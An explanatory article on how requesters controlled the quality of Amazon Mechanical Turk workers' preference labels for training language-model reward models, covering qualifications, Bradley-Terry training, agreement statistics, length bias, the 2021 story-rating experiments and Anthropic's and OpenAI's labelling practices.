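# Quality control of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in preference labelling for language models

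## How preference labels were bought on Mechanical Turk, and what a careless label does

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which Amazon opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Customers used it to tag photographs, transcribe recordings and run surveys, and some used it to collect human judgements for training language models, the programs behind chat assistants. The most common such judgement is the pairwise preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Each label costs little because a person only has to read two texts and click on one. But the buyer sees only the click, which doesn't show whether the person read either text. To control quality, MTurk buyers used entry conditions, trial tasks, hidden questions with known answers, and changes in pay.

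### The marketplace

On MTurk, requesters paid workers to complete units of work called HITs, short for "human intelligence tasks". A requester who wanted 10,000 comparisons posted 10,000 HITs, each with instructions and a pair of answers, and set the reward, the time limit, the requirements for workers and the number of workers per HIT. Amazon suggested using several workers per HIT for subjective questions, so that the requester could compare their responses.

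Workers browsed the HITs open to them and chose which to do. Accepting one started a timer, and submitting it brought up another of the same kind. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the work. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, requesters usually rejected work because the answer was wrong, the task was done badly or the worker had ignored the instructions. Amazon did not make the decision, and a worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester. If the requester did nothing within the 30 days, the system approved the work automatically. Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) repeated this rule for the last tasks when the site closed.

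Workers received the reward when the requester approved their work. The requester also paid Amazon a fee, which was 20% of rewards and bonuses according to Amazon's *Pricing* page. If ten or more workers did the same HIT, Amazon charged another 20% of the reward. Labelling 1,000 pairs with three workers each, at 20 cents a label, therefore cost $720, including $600 for the workers. With ten workers each, it cost $2,800.

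Workers earned the same 20 cents whether they read both answers to the end or only glanced at them, so careful workers earned much less per hour. In a transcription task, the requester could catch a careless worker by listening to the recording. A requester can't identify a careless worker from a click on answer B, because B may be better or the worker may honestly think it is.

By default any active worker could take any HIT. Requesters narrowed the field with "qualifications", of which these four came built in:

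- approval rate, the percentage of a worker's submitted HITs that requesters had accepted
- number of approved HITs, a rough measure of experience
- country (or US state), which Amazon took from the address that the worker had supplied
- the Masters qualification, a status that Amazon's statistical models gave to workers with high approval rates, long tenure and a varied record. Nobody could apply for it, Amazon could withdraw it, and requesters paid extra to use it.

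A worker had to meet every condition the requester set. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a technical reference for programmers, the system showed an approval rate of 100% for anyone with fewer than 100 submitted tasks, because a single rejection would otherwise move the figure by many points. A newcomer therefore passed a 95% filter, and Amazon told requesters who wanted to keep newcomers out to also require more than 100 approved tasks. Amazon's documents also defined the rate inconsistently. *QualificationRequirement* counted all the work a worker had ever submitted, while the guide *Selecting eligible workers* counted only past work for the requester in question.

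Approval rates and Masters status also depended on earlier requesters' decisions about other tasks, and a requester who approved everything unread raised a worker's rate as much as one who checked. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had workers mark the important words in short texts, which is a different task from preference labelling. They found obviously bad work at every approval rate they tried, and among Masters too.

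A requester could instead write a qualification test, made up of trial items, that workers had to pass before they could do the paid task. If the requester supplied an answer key, the system marked the test automatically. Setting up the test took some programming because Amazon's ordinary web interface did not support such tests.

### From clicks to a reward model

Developers ask for comparisons because people find them manageable. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, adds that rankings tend to be easier to collect than numerical scores, because reducing a text to one number is a hard and often ill-defined task on which people vary. But comparisons lose information. A label records only that one answer beat another,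 and both may be wrong. Some early interfaces asked workers how strongly they preferred an answer, on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced the response to a binary choice before training. The training data therefore did not distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

The labels go into a reward model, which is usually a language model refitted to output a single number, the reward, for any answer. Developers afterwards train the language model itself to produce answers with high rewards. To get from choices to numbers they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

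P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them.

Training starts from arbitrary rewards and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity that it minimises, the loss, is the average over all labels of

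−log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tabulates representative values of the loss. It is 0.05 when the model already scores the chosen answer 3 points ahead, 0.31 at 1 point ahead, 1.31 at 1 point behind, and 3.05 at 3 points behind. The loss is therefore large when a label contradicts a confident prediction, as a wrong label on an easy pair does. Let P be the probability that the model currently gives to the better answer, and let the gap be that answer's score minus the other's. Differentiating the loss shows that each correct label pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − P, and each wrong label pushes it down with a force of P. At a gap of 3, a wrong label pushes about twenty times as hard as a correct one. The total forces balance when P equals the share of correct labels, p, so the fitted gap is log(p / (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm.

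According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number captures them, that only the difference in rewards matters, and that labels are independent of one another, with no effects of the individual labeller. The formula has no term for who gave each label, and MTurk strained this last assumption most.

### Measuring agreement

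Without an answer key, requesters relied on agreement, meaning how often labellers give the same label to the same item. Raw agreement, the percentage of matching labels, overstates quality when one label is much more common than the other. If two people judge whether individual answers are acceptable, and each says yes nine times out of ten without reading, they will agree on 82% of the items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

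Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that the labels show with the disagreement that chance would produce from the same mix of labels:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the two non-readers score about 0 despite their 82% agreement. Negative values mean that labellers disagree more than they would by chance. Alpha handles any number of labellers and missing labels, which suits a marketplace where each worker labelled a different handful of items. Content analysts usually require at least 0.80 and accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

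### A pool with clickers in it

Suppose careful workers supply 80% of the labels and are right 85% of the time, while random clickers supply the other 20% and are right half the time. The share of correct labels is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 78%. Two labels on the same pair agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%. Labels from careful workers alone would produce a reward gap of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, between the two responses. Labels from the whole pool produce a gap of log(0.78/0.22), or 1.27.

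The calculation assumes that each pair has a right answer and that errors are independent, so that one worker's mistake makes another's no likelier. It also treats all pairs as equally hard, and the effect changes when they are not:

| Careful workers right | Whole pool right | Gap, careful workers only | Gap, whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 85% | 78% | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

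Random clicks compress the scale here without reversing the order, and they compress it most where the difference between the answers is clearest. Half of the random clicks go to the worse answer no matter how bad it is, so the pool's preference for the better one cannot exceed 90%, and the gap cannot exceed 2.20.

A low alpha on preference labels is, by itself, poor evidence that workers were careless. If the better answer is equally often on the left and on the right, chance agreement is 50% and the pool's alpha is about 0.31. If every random clicker were dismissed, the remaining careful workers would agree with one another 74.5% of the time, for an alpha of 0.49, which is still far below the usual standard.

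Real disagreement lowers it further. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make preference judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable people may differ. Mistakes are also more common when two answers are close. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) draws on psychological work about how people compare things, and its simulations make mislabelling likelier when two answers have similar scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* places most annotation errors among slight preferences. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged as noise 125,334 of the 321,600 labels (39%) in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. That is well above the 22% in the imaginary pool, but it is an estimate. The same paper holds that complex or ambiguous prompts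 draw more disagreement, so the figure can't be taken as the share of labels that came from people who weren't trying.

The standard remedy for random error is to collect more labels. A majority vote of three labels on each pair from the mixed pool is right about 88% of the time, which is slightly better than one careful worker but costs three times as much. A vote of five is right 93% of the time. A requester can instead pay for labels on more pairs and let the errors cancel in training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated noisy labels rather than studying workers. Although 33.6% of its 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions, the improvement trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels may need larger samples before the trend shows clearly.

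A cheaper method is to identify the workers who click at random. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), who name MTurk among the platforms they have in mind, add a term for the labeller to the Bradley-Terry formula. They multiply the reward gap by a number for each worker, which is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for a random clicker and −1 for someone who reliably picks the worse answer. Their algorithm estimates these numbers and the rewards together, using the current estimate of each to update the other, without test questions (items with known answers, hidden among the real ones). In their experiments on real and synthetic data, it beat the existing methods and still performed well when the pool contained many spammers.

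### When the errors point the same way

If the random clickers are replaced by people who always choose the longer answer, and the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, overall accuracy is still 78%, but it is 88% when the better answer is longer and 68% when it is shorter. When two answers are equally good, the careful workers divide evenly and the others all choose the longer answer, which therefore gets 60% of the labels. The reward model then scores it 0.41 higher. More labels from this pool will not remove that difference, because it is a correct estimate of how these workers choose.

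Raw agreement is slightly higher in the second pool, at 68% rather than 66%, so a requester who judged by agreement alone would think that pool was better. Once workers who take the shortcut of picking the longer answer supply more than about 41% of the labels, the longer answer wins even when it is worse. Random clickers do not have this effect at any share below 100%. Above the 41% threshold, collecting more labels per pair makes the result less accurate when the shorter answer is better. If half the pool takes the shortcut, a single label on such a pair is right 42.5% of the time, while a majority of three is right only 39% of the time.

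Estimating workers' reliability does not guarantee protection against careless labels either. In the formula that Shejole and colleagues use, reversing the sign of every reward and every worker's reliability score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data alone therefore cannot show which workers are reading carefully, and if enough workers choose responses by length, the algorithm will rate them as the reliable ones.

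Length is the best-documented candidate for such a shortcut. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 model outputs with a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons and found a strong correlation between score and length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length skew in the labels themselves. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning dramatically amplified a slight skew in the preference data.

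None of this proves that the workers were lazy. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which aims to remove the bias, acknowledges that people often favour detail and that detailed answers are longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports that when researchers balanced the lengths in the training data, overall accuracy in predicting preferences fell, and failures more than doubled on prompts where labellers favour the longer response. A shortcut unrelated to quality is much easier to deal with. If some workers always click on the left-hand answer, the requester can shuffle the sides separately for each worker, which turns their labels into random noise that more data will average out. The requester can't shuffle length in this way because it is a property of the answer itself.

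## Workers who hurried through long texts: the story-rating experiments of 2021

Requesters who suspected workers of taking shortcuts could check the time MTurk recorded for each HIT, but these times were often far too long. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) found one worker whose average time per HIT was 360 seconds according to MTurk but actually 22 seconds.

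In the 2021 experiments, workers rated short stories, some written by people and some by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The ratings were collected to evaluate GPT-2's output, not to train a model, and in most of the experiments workers scored one story at a time, so the results don't automatically hold for preference labels. But the workers read passages about as long as a short chatbot answer for a fixed 20 cents each, so they had the same reason to hurry as preference labellers.

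### How the experiments worked

Karpinska and colleagues first surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used MTurk to evaluate generated text. Of these, 32 did not report which qualifications workers needed, and 35 did not report how much workers were paid. The most common design had three workers score each text on a five-point scale, so Karpinska and colleagues used it in their experiments.

The stories came from a Reddit forum where users write fiction from a given premise, for example that you are a dentist whom nine other dentists are hunting. Karpinska and colleagues drew 200 of these prompts at random. For each one they took a story by a Reddit user and a story by a GPT-2 model that they had trained further on the forum's stories, and they cut every story to at most 150 words. Workers then gave it a score from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities:

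- grammar
- coherence, meaning how well the sentences fit together
- relevance to the prompt
- likability, meaning how enjoyable the story was

Each experiment used new workers and started on a weekday between 11:00 and 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, so that the time of day could not explain differences between experiments. MTurk did not limit how many HITs one worker could do. Most workers rated only one or two stories, while a few rated more than half of the stories.

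For comparison, three English teachers rated all 400 stories through the same interface. They rated the 200 written by people first and the 200 written by GPT-2 a week later. Nobody told them that a program had written the second set. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $187.50 from the teachers and $144 from MTurk workers, including Amazon's fee.

### Correcting the work times

MTurk started a separate timer for each HIT when a worker accepted it. Many workers accepted several HITs at once, opened them in different browser tabs and completed them one after another while all the timers ran. If someone accepted ten HITs together and spent 20 seconds on each, MTurk recorded 20 seconds for the first, 40 for the second and 200 for the tenth, an average of 110 seconds.

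Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between a worker's consecutive submissions, which gives the correct 20 seconds in this example. For the worker with the reported mean of 360 seconds, the corrected mean was 22 seconds and the median was 13. The stories averaged roughly 135 words, so reading one in 13 seconds would require about 600 words a minute and leave no time to choose four scores. The fastest teacher needed about four times as long. The researchers had set the pay at 20 cents per HIT, expecting each HIT to take 50 to 55 seconds, for an hourly wage of about $14. At 13 seconds per HIT, that rate came to $55 an hour.

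They then treated a median of 40 seconds as a lenient minimum for careful work. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median was below this, with a range of 20% to 72% across experiments. Only one of the 45 surveyed papers had reported corrected times, so other researchers could easily have missed the problem.

The corrected measure is also imperfect, because some workers accepted a batch of HITs, waited, and then submitted them all in quick succession. A worker who had read ten stories properly before submitting the first would have had a median time of a few seconds, so the 42% may include some careful readers.

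Pauses between batches distort the averages in the opposite direction. Workers averaged 135.3 seconds per story on the first day of rating human stories, and 91.5 seconds on GPT-2's. The teachers slowed down, from 69.8 seconds on the human stories to 87.3 on GPT-2's, because they were trying to work out what the writer had meant by the strange passages. The workers' averages are only weak evidence, though they suggest that workers hurried through the text that needed more care. The two averages come from different people, and Karpinska and colleagues warn that the mean is a poor guide for workers who submit in batches. If the averages measured reading time, the workers would have spent nearly twice as long as the teachers on the human stories. The teachers' slowdown is better evidence, since the same three people rated both sets.

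### Approval filters and day-to-day changes

Karpinska and colleagues tested MTurk's entry conditions by giving the human-written stories to four groups of workers. The first group was open to anyone. The second required an approval rate above 90%, the third also required at least 1,000 approved HITs, and the fourth added an address in one of five English-speaking countries.

The approval-rate and experience requirements made little difference. Coherence scores, which should be high for human-written stories, were 3.92 with no filter, 4.07 with the approval-rate requirement and 3.85 with both requirements. The country requirement seemed to help more. Coherence rose to 4.11, and Krippendorff's alpha for grammar rose from 0.05 to 0.21, which is still very low.

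Karpinska and colleagues then repeated the fourth experiment on two more days, with identical settings and new workers. On the second day, alpha was −0.03 for both grammar and coherence, lower than in the unfiltered group. On the third day, agreement recovered, but the average relevance score fell from 3.71 to 3.46. The apparent gain in agreement from the country requirement was thus no larger than the difference between workers on different days, and a requester who ran the task once would not have known whether that day's results were typical.

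Workers' country did affect the scores themselves. Workers with the same approval record, but from countries where English is not the main language, gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence, compared with at least 3.92 on each of the three days. Karpinska and colleagues recommend the country requirement for English text, although they cite research that found many workers used virtual private networks to get into tasks meant for people in the United States.

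The approval filter did little because almost everyone passed it. Requesters seldom rejected work, and by one estimate cited in the paper, 95% of workers had an approval rate of 98% or more. Karpinska and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter that required a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, but workers with a median time below 40 seconds still supplied 35% of the ratings.

Removing the fast workers afterwards had a clearer effect. In the second day's ratings, it raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, and the grammar score from 3.86 to 4.04, while relevance and likability hardly changed. The increases are what one would expect if the fast workers had been choosing scores at random, because random choices on a five-point scale average 3 and pull down the score of a good story. The paper reports these filtered scores only for human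 stories, so they don't show whether the slower workers would also have given GPT-2 lower marks. The filter also left many stories with fewer than three ratings, so a requester would have had to pay for replacements.

### Scores for human and machine stories

All the workers in this comparison had passed the approval, experience and country requirements:

| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
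|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The teachers preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, which GPT-2 usually got right. The largest gap in their ratings was 1.28 points, for relevance, because many of GPT-2's stories soon strayed from the prompt. In the workers' ratings, the relevance gap was 0.27 points on the first two days and 0.02 on the third. The workers' preference for the human stories was statistically significant for coherence and relevance on day 1, for relevance and likability on day 2, and only for coherence on day 3.

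The workers rated the coherence of GPT-2's stories at 3.82, close to the teachers' 3.73. One passage of the paper gives the workers' score as 4.11, but that is their first-day score for human stories. Compared with the teachers, the workers mainly underrated the coherence of the human stories and overrated the relevance of GPT-2's. To judge relevance, a worker had to read the prompt and enough of the story to notice if it changed the subject.

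Haste is only part of the explanation. Workers with the same qualifications told the two kinds of story apart when they saw both side by side, so some of those who saw a single story probably lacked a standard to judge it by. The teachers said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scales, and most workers never rated that many.

The teachers did not agree with one another much either. Their alpha for coherence was 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's, and it reached 0.54 only for the relevance of GPT-2's stories. When two of them met to discuss 60 disputed cases, they attributed about a fifth to their own lapses and eventually agreed on 80%. Three teachers are also a small sample, but Karpinska and colleagues repeated the comparison with three others from Upwork, a freelancing site, who also scored the human stories higher on coherence, relevance and likability.

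### What workers judged by

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked MTurk workers whether a person or a machine had written a passage and had them explain their answers. The 780 workers in the first experiment each read five passages of 100 words or a little more, taken from stories, news articles or recipes, and earned $1.25 for the set. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was the larger GPT-3.

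Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the workers' explanations from the GPT-3 groups by subject. Form, which covers spelling, grammar, style and layout, accounted for 47% of the labels, and the meaning of the text for 25%. The rest concerned what the workers believed machines could do. Form was a poor guide because GPT-3 already wrote fluently, and its mistakes were more often factual errors or contradictions. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Some took a spelling mistake as a sign of a person, and others as a sign of a machine.

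These explanations came from workers who had passed a check, so many workers still judged the texts by surface features after the obviously careless ones had been removed. Across all their experiments, Clark and colleagues rejected 445 participants (18.6%) for reasons such as copying their explanation from the passage or writing one too vague to interpret.

In a second experiment, other workers began with three practice passages and saw the right answer and the reasons for it after each. The share of workers' own explanations that concerned meaning doubled to 50%, while the share about form fell to 32.5%. Accuracy rose only to 55%, so the practice changed what workers looked at more than it improved their accuracy. Clark and colleagues argue that small batches of work with an incentive for speed encourage people to judge fluency, which takes the least reading. But they did not vary the pay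 or the time, and GPT-3's text may have been hard to identify. The task also differed from preference labelling because workers had to identify machine-written text, not choose the better answer.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used a task closer to preference labelling. Their workers compared two answers to the same question and chose the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, wrote 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some had factual errors, and some imitated a learner's English. Each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Pairing every version with every other version for the same question, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons.

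Wu and Aji used stricter conditions than most requesters. Workers had to be in the United States, with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%. No worker could label more than 20 pairs, which kept a few prolific people from dominating as they had in the story experiments. Workers also could not submit an answer for the first 20 seconds. In total, 377 workers took part. For comparison, twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 pairs.

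Wu and Aji turned the choices into scores using Elo, the rating system from chess. Elo scores follow the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, scaled so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated version. Every version starts at 1,000.

| Version of the answer | Workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
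| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Yet the workers scored long correct answers just 66 points above long answers with major errors, which means that the correct answer would win only about 59% of the time, if a tie counts as half a win. For the experts, the figure is about 83%. The workers also scored the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones, while the experts did the reverse. The workers scored correct answers 121 points lower when they were half as long, nearly twice the difference that several major errors made.

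The experts also scored the long version of every answer above the short one, so the workers' preference for length does not by itself show that they hurried. Their weak response to errors is stronger evidence of haste. When Wu and Aji later asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, the workers still gave short correct answers 963 points for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955.

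The 20-second delay was too short to ensure that anyone read the answers. Reading two 100-word answers in that time requires a speed of 600 words a minute, about what the 13-second worker would have needed. The experts took roughly two minutes per pair. The delay also measured only how long a page was open, so a worker with several tabs could wait in one while working in another. It ruled out instant clicks, but Wu and Aji had no group without a delay, so their results can't show whether it improved the labels.

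More attentive people also miss factual errors, especially when the answer is worded confidently. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited participants from Prolific, another site for paid online tasks, rather than MTurk. They admitted only native English speakers with a perfect approval record, and the median pay was over £13 an hour. They instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked participants to mark errors in the answers and told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample themselves.

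In answers written with no instruction about tone, participants marked factual errors in 4.3%, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. Participants marked errors in 2.2% of the confident answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones, compared with the researchers' 24.6% and 12.5%. The researchers' judgements are not a perfect standard, but they found the most errors in the confident answers, where participants noticed the fewest. Confident answers also tended to get higher scores for overall quality, as did longer ones, up to the length at which they began to repeat themselves.

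Hosking and colleagues had tested attention in a related experiment by occasionally showing an answer to a different prompt. Participants scored it below the other answer over 97% of the time. Someone who skims can see that an answer is about the wrong subject, but finding a false statement in a fluent paragraph takes much more work. This test therefore catches people who click at random but not people who skim.

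### Reading times in preference labelling

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, excluding extreme times, just to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. At the 20 cents paid in the story experiments, that would come to $1.72 an hour.

Careful people also read at very different speeds. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a speed of about 550 words a minute. The researchers kept the data from very fast readers, citing their training in literary analysis and their steady pace. The training is a reasonable explanation for the speed, but the steady pace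 is weaker evidence of careful reading, because someone who clicks without reading can also keep a steady pace.

The total time a person spends on an answer does not show which parts they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text and had people uncover it with the mouse as they read. They recruited 300 people on Prolific to label 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with three people labelling each pair. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of the answers, so they would have missed any mistakes there. The blurring makes reading more laborious and may have encouraged some of the skipping. But de Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items, in which people would have had even more to skip.

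Participants re-read some of the text in 54% of trials, most often the answer they then chose. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement among the three labellers, but long reading times were associated with lower agreement, which de Langis and colleagues connect with uncertainty. Filtering preference labels by a minimum time is therefore riskier than the 13-second example suggests. It removes people who did not read, but it can also remove quick, correct choices on easy pairs, leaving a larger share of difficult pairs.

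In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) treat a quick choice as a possible sign of a strong preference. Since some people read faster than others and some texts take longer to read, their method compares times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one person. It trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the choice was faster. In tests with simulated choices and times, where the times depended on preference strength, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. But if a worker clicked through HITs without reading them, the method would treat that worker's fastest clicks as the strongest preferences.

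## A small chosen group: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data of 2022

Anthropic collected its best-known preference labels mostly from MTurk workers. Its researchers picked a small group of people and stayed in daily contact with them, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers did not set a minimum reading time, hide test questions among the tasks or screen workers by how often they agreed with others. Anthropic used the labels to train reward models and then a chat assistant, and published them as HH-RLHF. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 200 models trained with this dataset.

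### A choice at every turn

Workers compared replies while holding written conversations with a language model. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

For the helpfulness data, workers asked a model for advice or for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke a model into behaving badly ("red teaming") and chose the more harmful reply. The published data lists the less harmful reply as the preferred one. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones.

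Workers also marked how strong each preference was. The researchers instructed them to use the buttons near the middle when two replies were equally good or bad. Comparisons with the weakest preference were left out, and the rest counted equally. Workers could therefore keep a tie out of the data only if they recognised it.

The format gave workers a reason to read the replies, because it was hard to write a sensible next message without doing so. But a worker could continue the conversation after reading only the chosen reply, or only its first lines.

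### How Anthropic chose and paid the workers

Bai and colleagues first invited MTurk workers in the United States who had the Masters qualification. They also tried the general and international pools, where the work looked considerably worse in spot-checks, but they made no systematic comparison. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, which they judged mainly on sophistication and variety. They kept a list of "select" workers and banned a few people whose data was very poor.

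They hired others through Upwork, the freelancing site, after similarly light vetting. The select group had about 30 people, roughly half from Upwork and half from MTurk. A larger group of MTurk workers received tasks less regularly, mostly red teaming.

With so few people, each worker's habits have a large effect on the data. If 20 workers supplied 80% of all the comparisons, each supplied about 6,500 on average. Random mistakes average out over that many labels, but one worker's consistent preference for long or chatty replies affects thousands of them.

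The researchers messaged the select workers every day on Slack to announce tasks, give guidance and discuss difficult cases, and the workers used it to report faults. When workers reported that some models were slow to reply, the researchers raised the pay for conversations with those models. They tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and they often gave bonuses to MTurk workers who lost time to technical problems, because those workers were not paid by the hour.

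MTurk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of the select group's comparisons in a week, although the group had similar numbers of MTurk and Upwork workers. The average MTurk worker therefore did about four to six times as many as the average Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues explain that MTurk workers took on more tasks and that pay per task encouraged quicker conversations. They found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But they don't report working times or label quality for each platform, so it is unclear how much of the extra output came from haste or longer hours.

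Close contact did not get workers to check facts. The detailed instructions told workers that the model often invented facts and websites, and that they should verify specific claims. But workers often preferred replies with broken links, which they could have discovered by clicking. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking. Participants in Hosking and colleagues' study were also told to look facts up, and they too missed most errors.

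### The checks that did not fit

Test questions and agreement checks are hard to use when every worker writes a different conversation. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations, but agreement between the reviewer and the worker who wrote the conversation was a poor guide to quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, the replies became harder to choose between, so workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. A filter based on agreement could have removed some of the best workers. The researchers also kept updating the models, so workers were judging different replies from one week to the next.

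The researchers judged workers by their writing because they conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also better at choosing between replies. They considered rating workers by their performance as reviewers, but decided not to rely on those ratings because they matched the researchers' own spot-checks of the writing poorly. This poor match also counts somewhat against the conjecture, because reviewing other people's comparisons is closer to the labelling task than writing is.

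### What 63% agreement means

Bai and colleagues measured agreement only afterwards. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the workers made the same choice about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with similar projects. They suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. With a sample of this size, the 63% figure also has a margin of error of about five points either way.

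The 63% agreement rate alone doesn't show how accurate the workers were. They were right 63% of the time if the researchers were always right, but about 75% of the time if both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes.

The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned from the workers' labels. Some of the workers' errors may have been random and cancelled out in training, but the model had also been trained earlier on other preference data. On a separate test that Anthropic had written, the reward model picked the better reply 86% of the time, while another group reported a human average of 75%. In its three most confident mistakes, the model preferred a polished but misleading reply to an honest admission of ignorance. Workers who rewarded dead links could have taught it that preference, though Bai and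 colleagues point out that people had written the misleading replies, and the model had trained only on machine-written replies.

### OpenAI's contractor teams

OpenAI used contractors for similar work in the same period. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, it hired about 40 people through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). These labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group who produced no training data.

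OpenAI's contractors for WebGPT, a 2021 model that searched the web to answer questions, also came from Upwork and Scale AI. Most had a degree. They worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that the researchers checked by hand, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison, with the model's citations to help them.

People disagreed about whether such contractors really differed from MTurk workers. In one online exchange, a critic described human feedback in practice as mostly MTurk workers thinking about a problem for a few minutes. A member of the WebGPT team replied that this was inaccurate, and estimated that collecting the data carefully had taken about a third of the project's effort, or two thirds counting the citations. The critic accepted that spending minutes rather than seconds on each comparison mattered, but still saw little difference between the platforms, arguing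 that Scale AI had once used MTurk workers itself and that most MTurk workers had degrees.

Anthropic's survey supports the critic on education. Of 115 workers in its larger MTurk group, 74 (64%) had at least a college degree, compared with 20 of 28 (71%) in the select group, about half of whom came from Upwork. But similarly educated workers can produce different labels. The WebGPT contractors had completed a checked trial and had ten minutes for each comparison, while an MTurk worker on a fixed price per task earned less per hour by taking that long.

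### Why these agreement rates cannot be ranked

Anthropic measured how often workers agreed with researchers (63%), while OpenAI measured how often labellers agreed with one another (72.6% and 77.3%), so the lower figure does not show that Anthropic's workers were less careful. People who work from the same instructions can share the same mistakes, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate.

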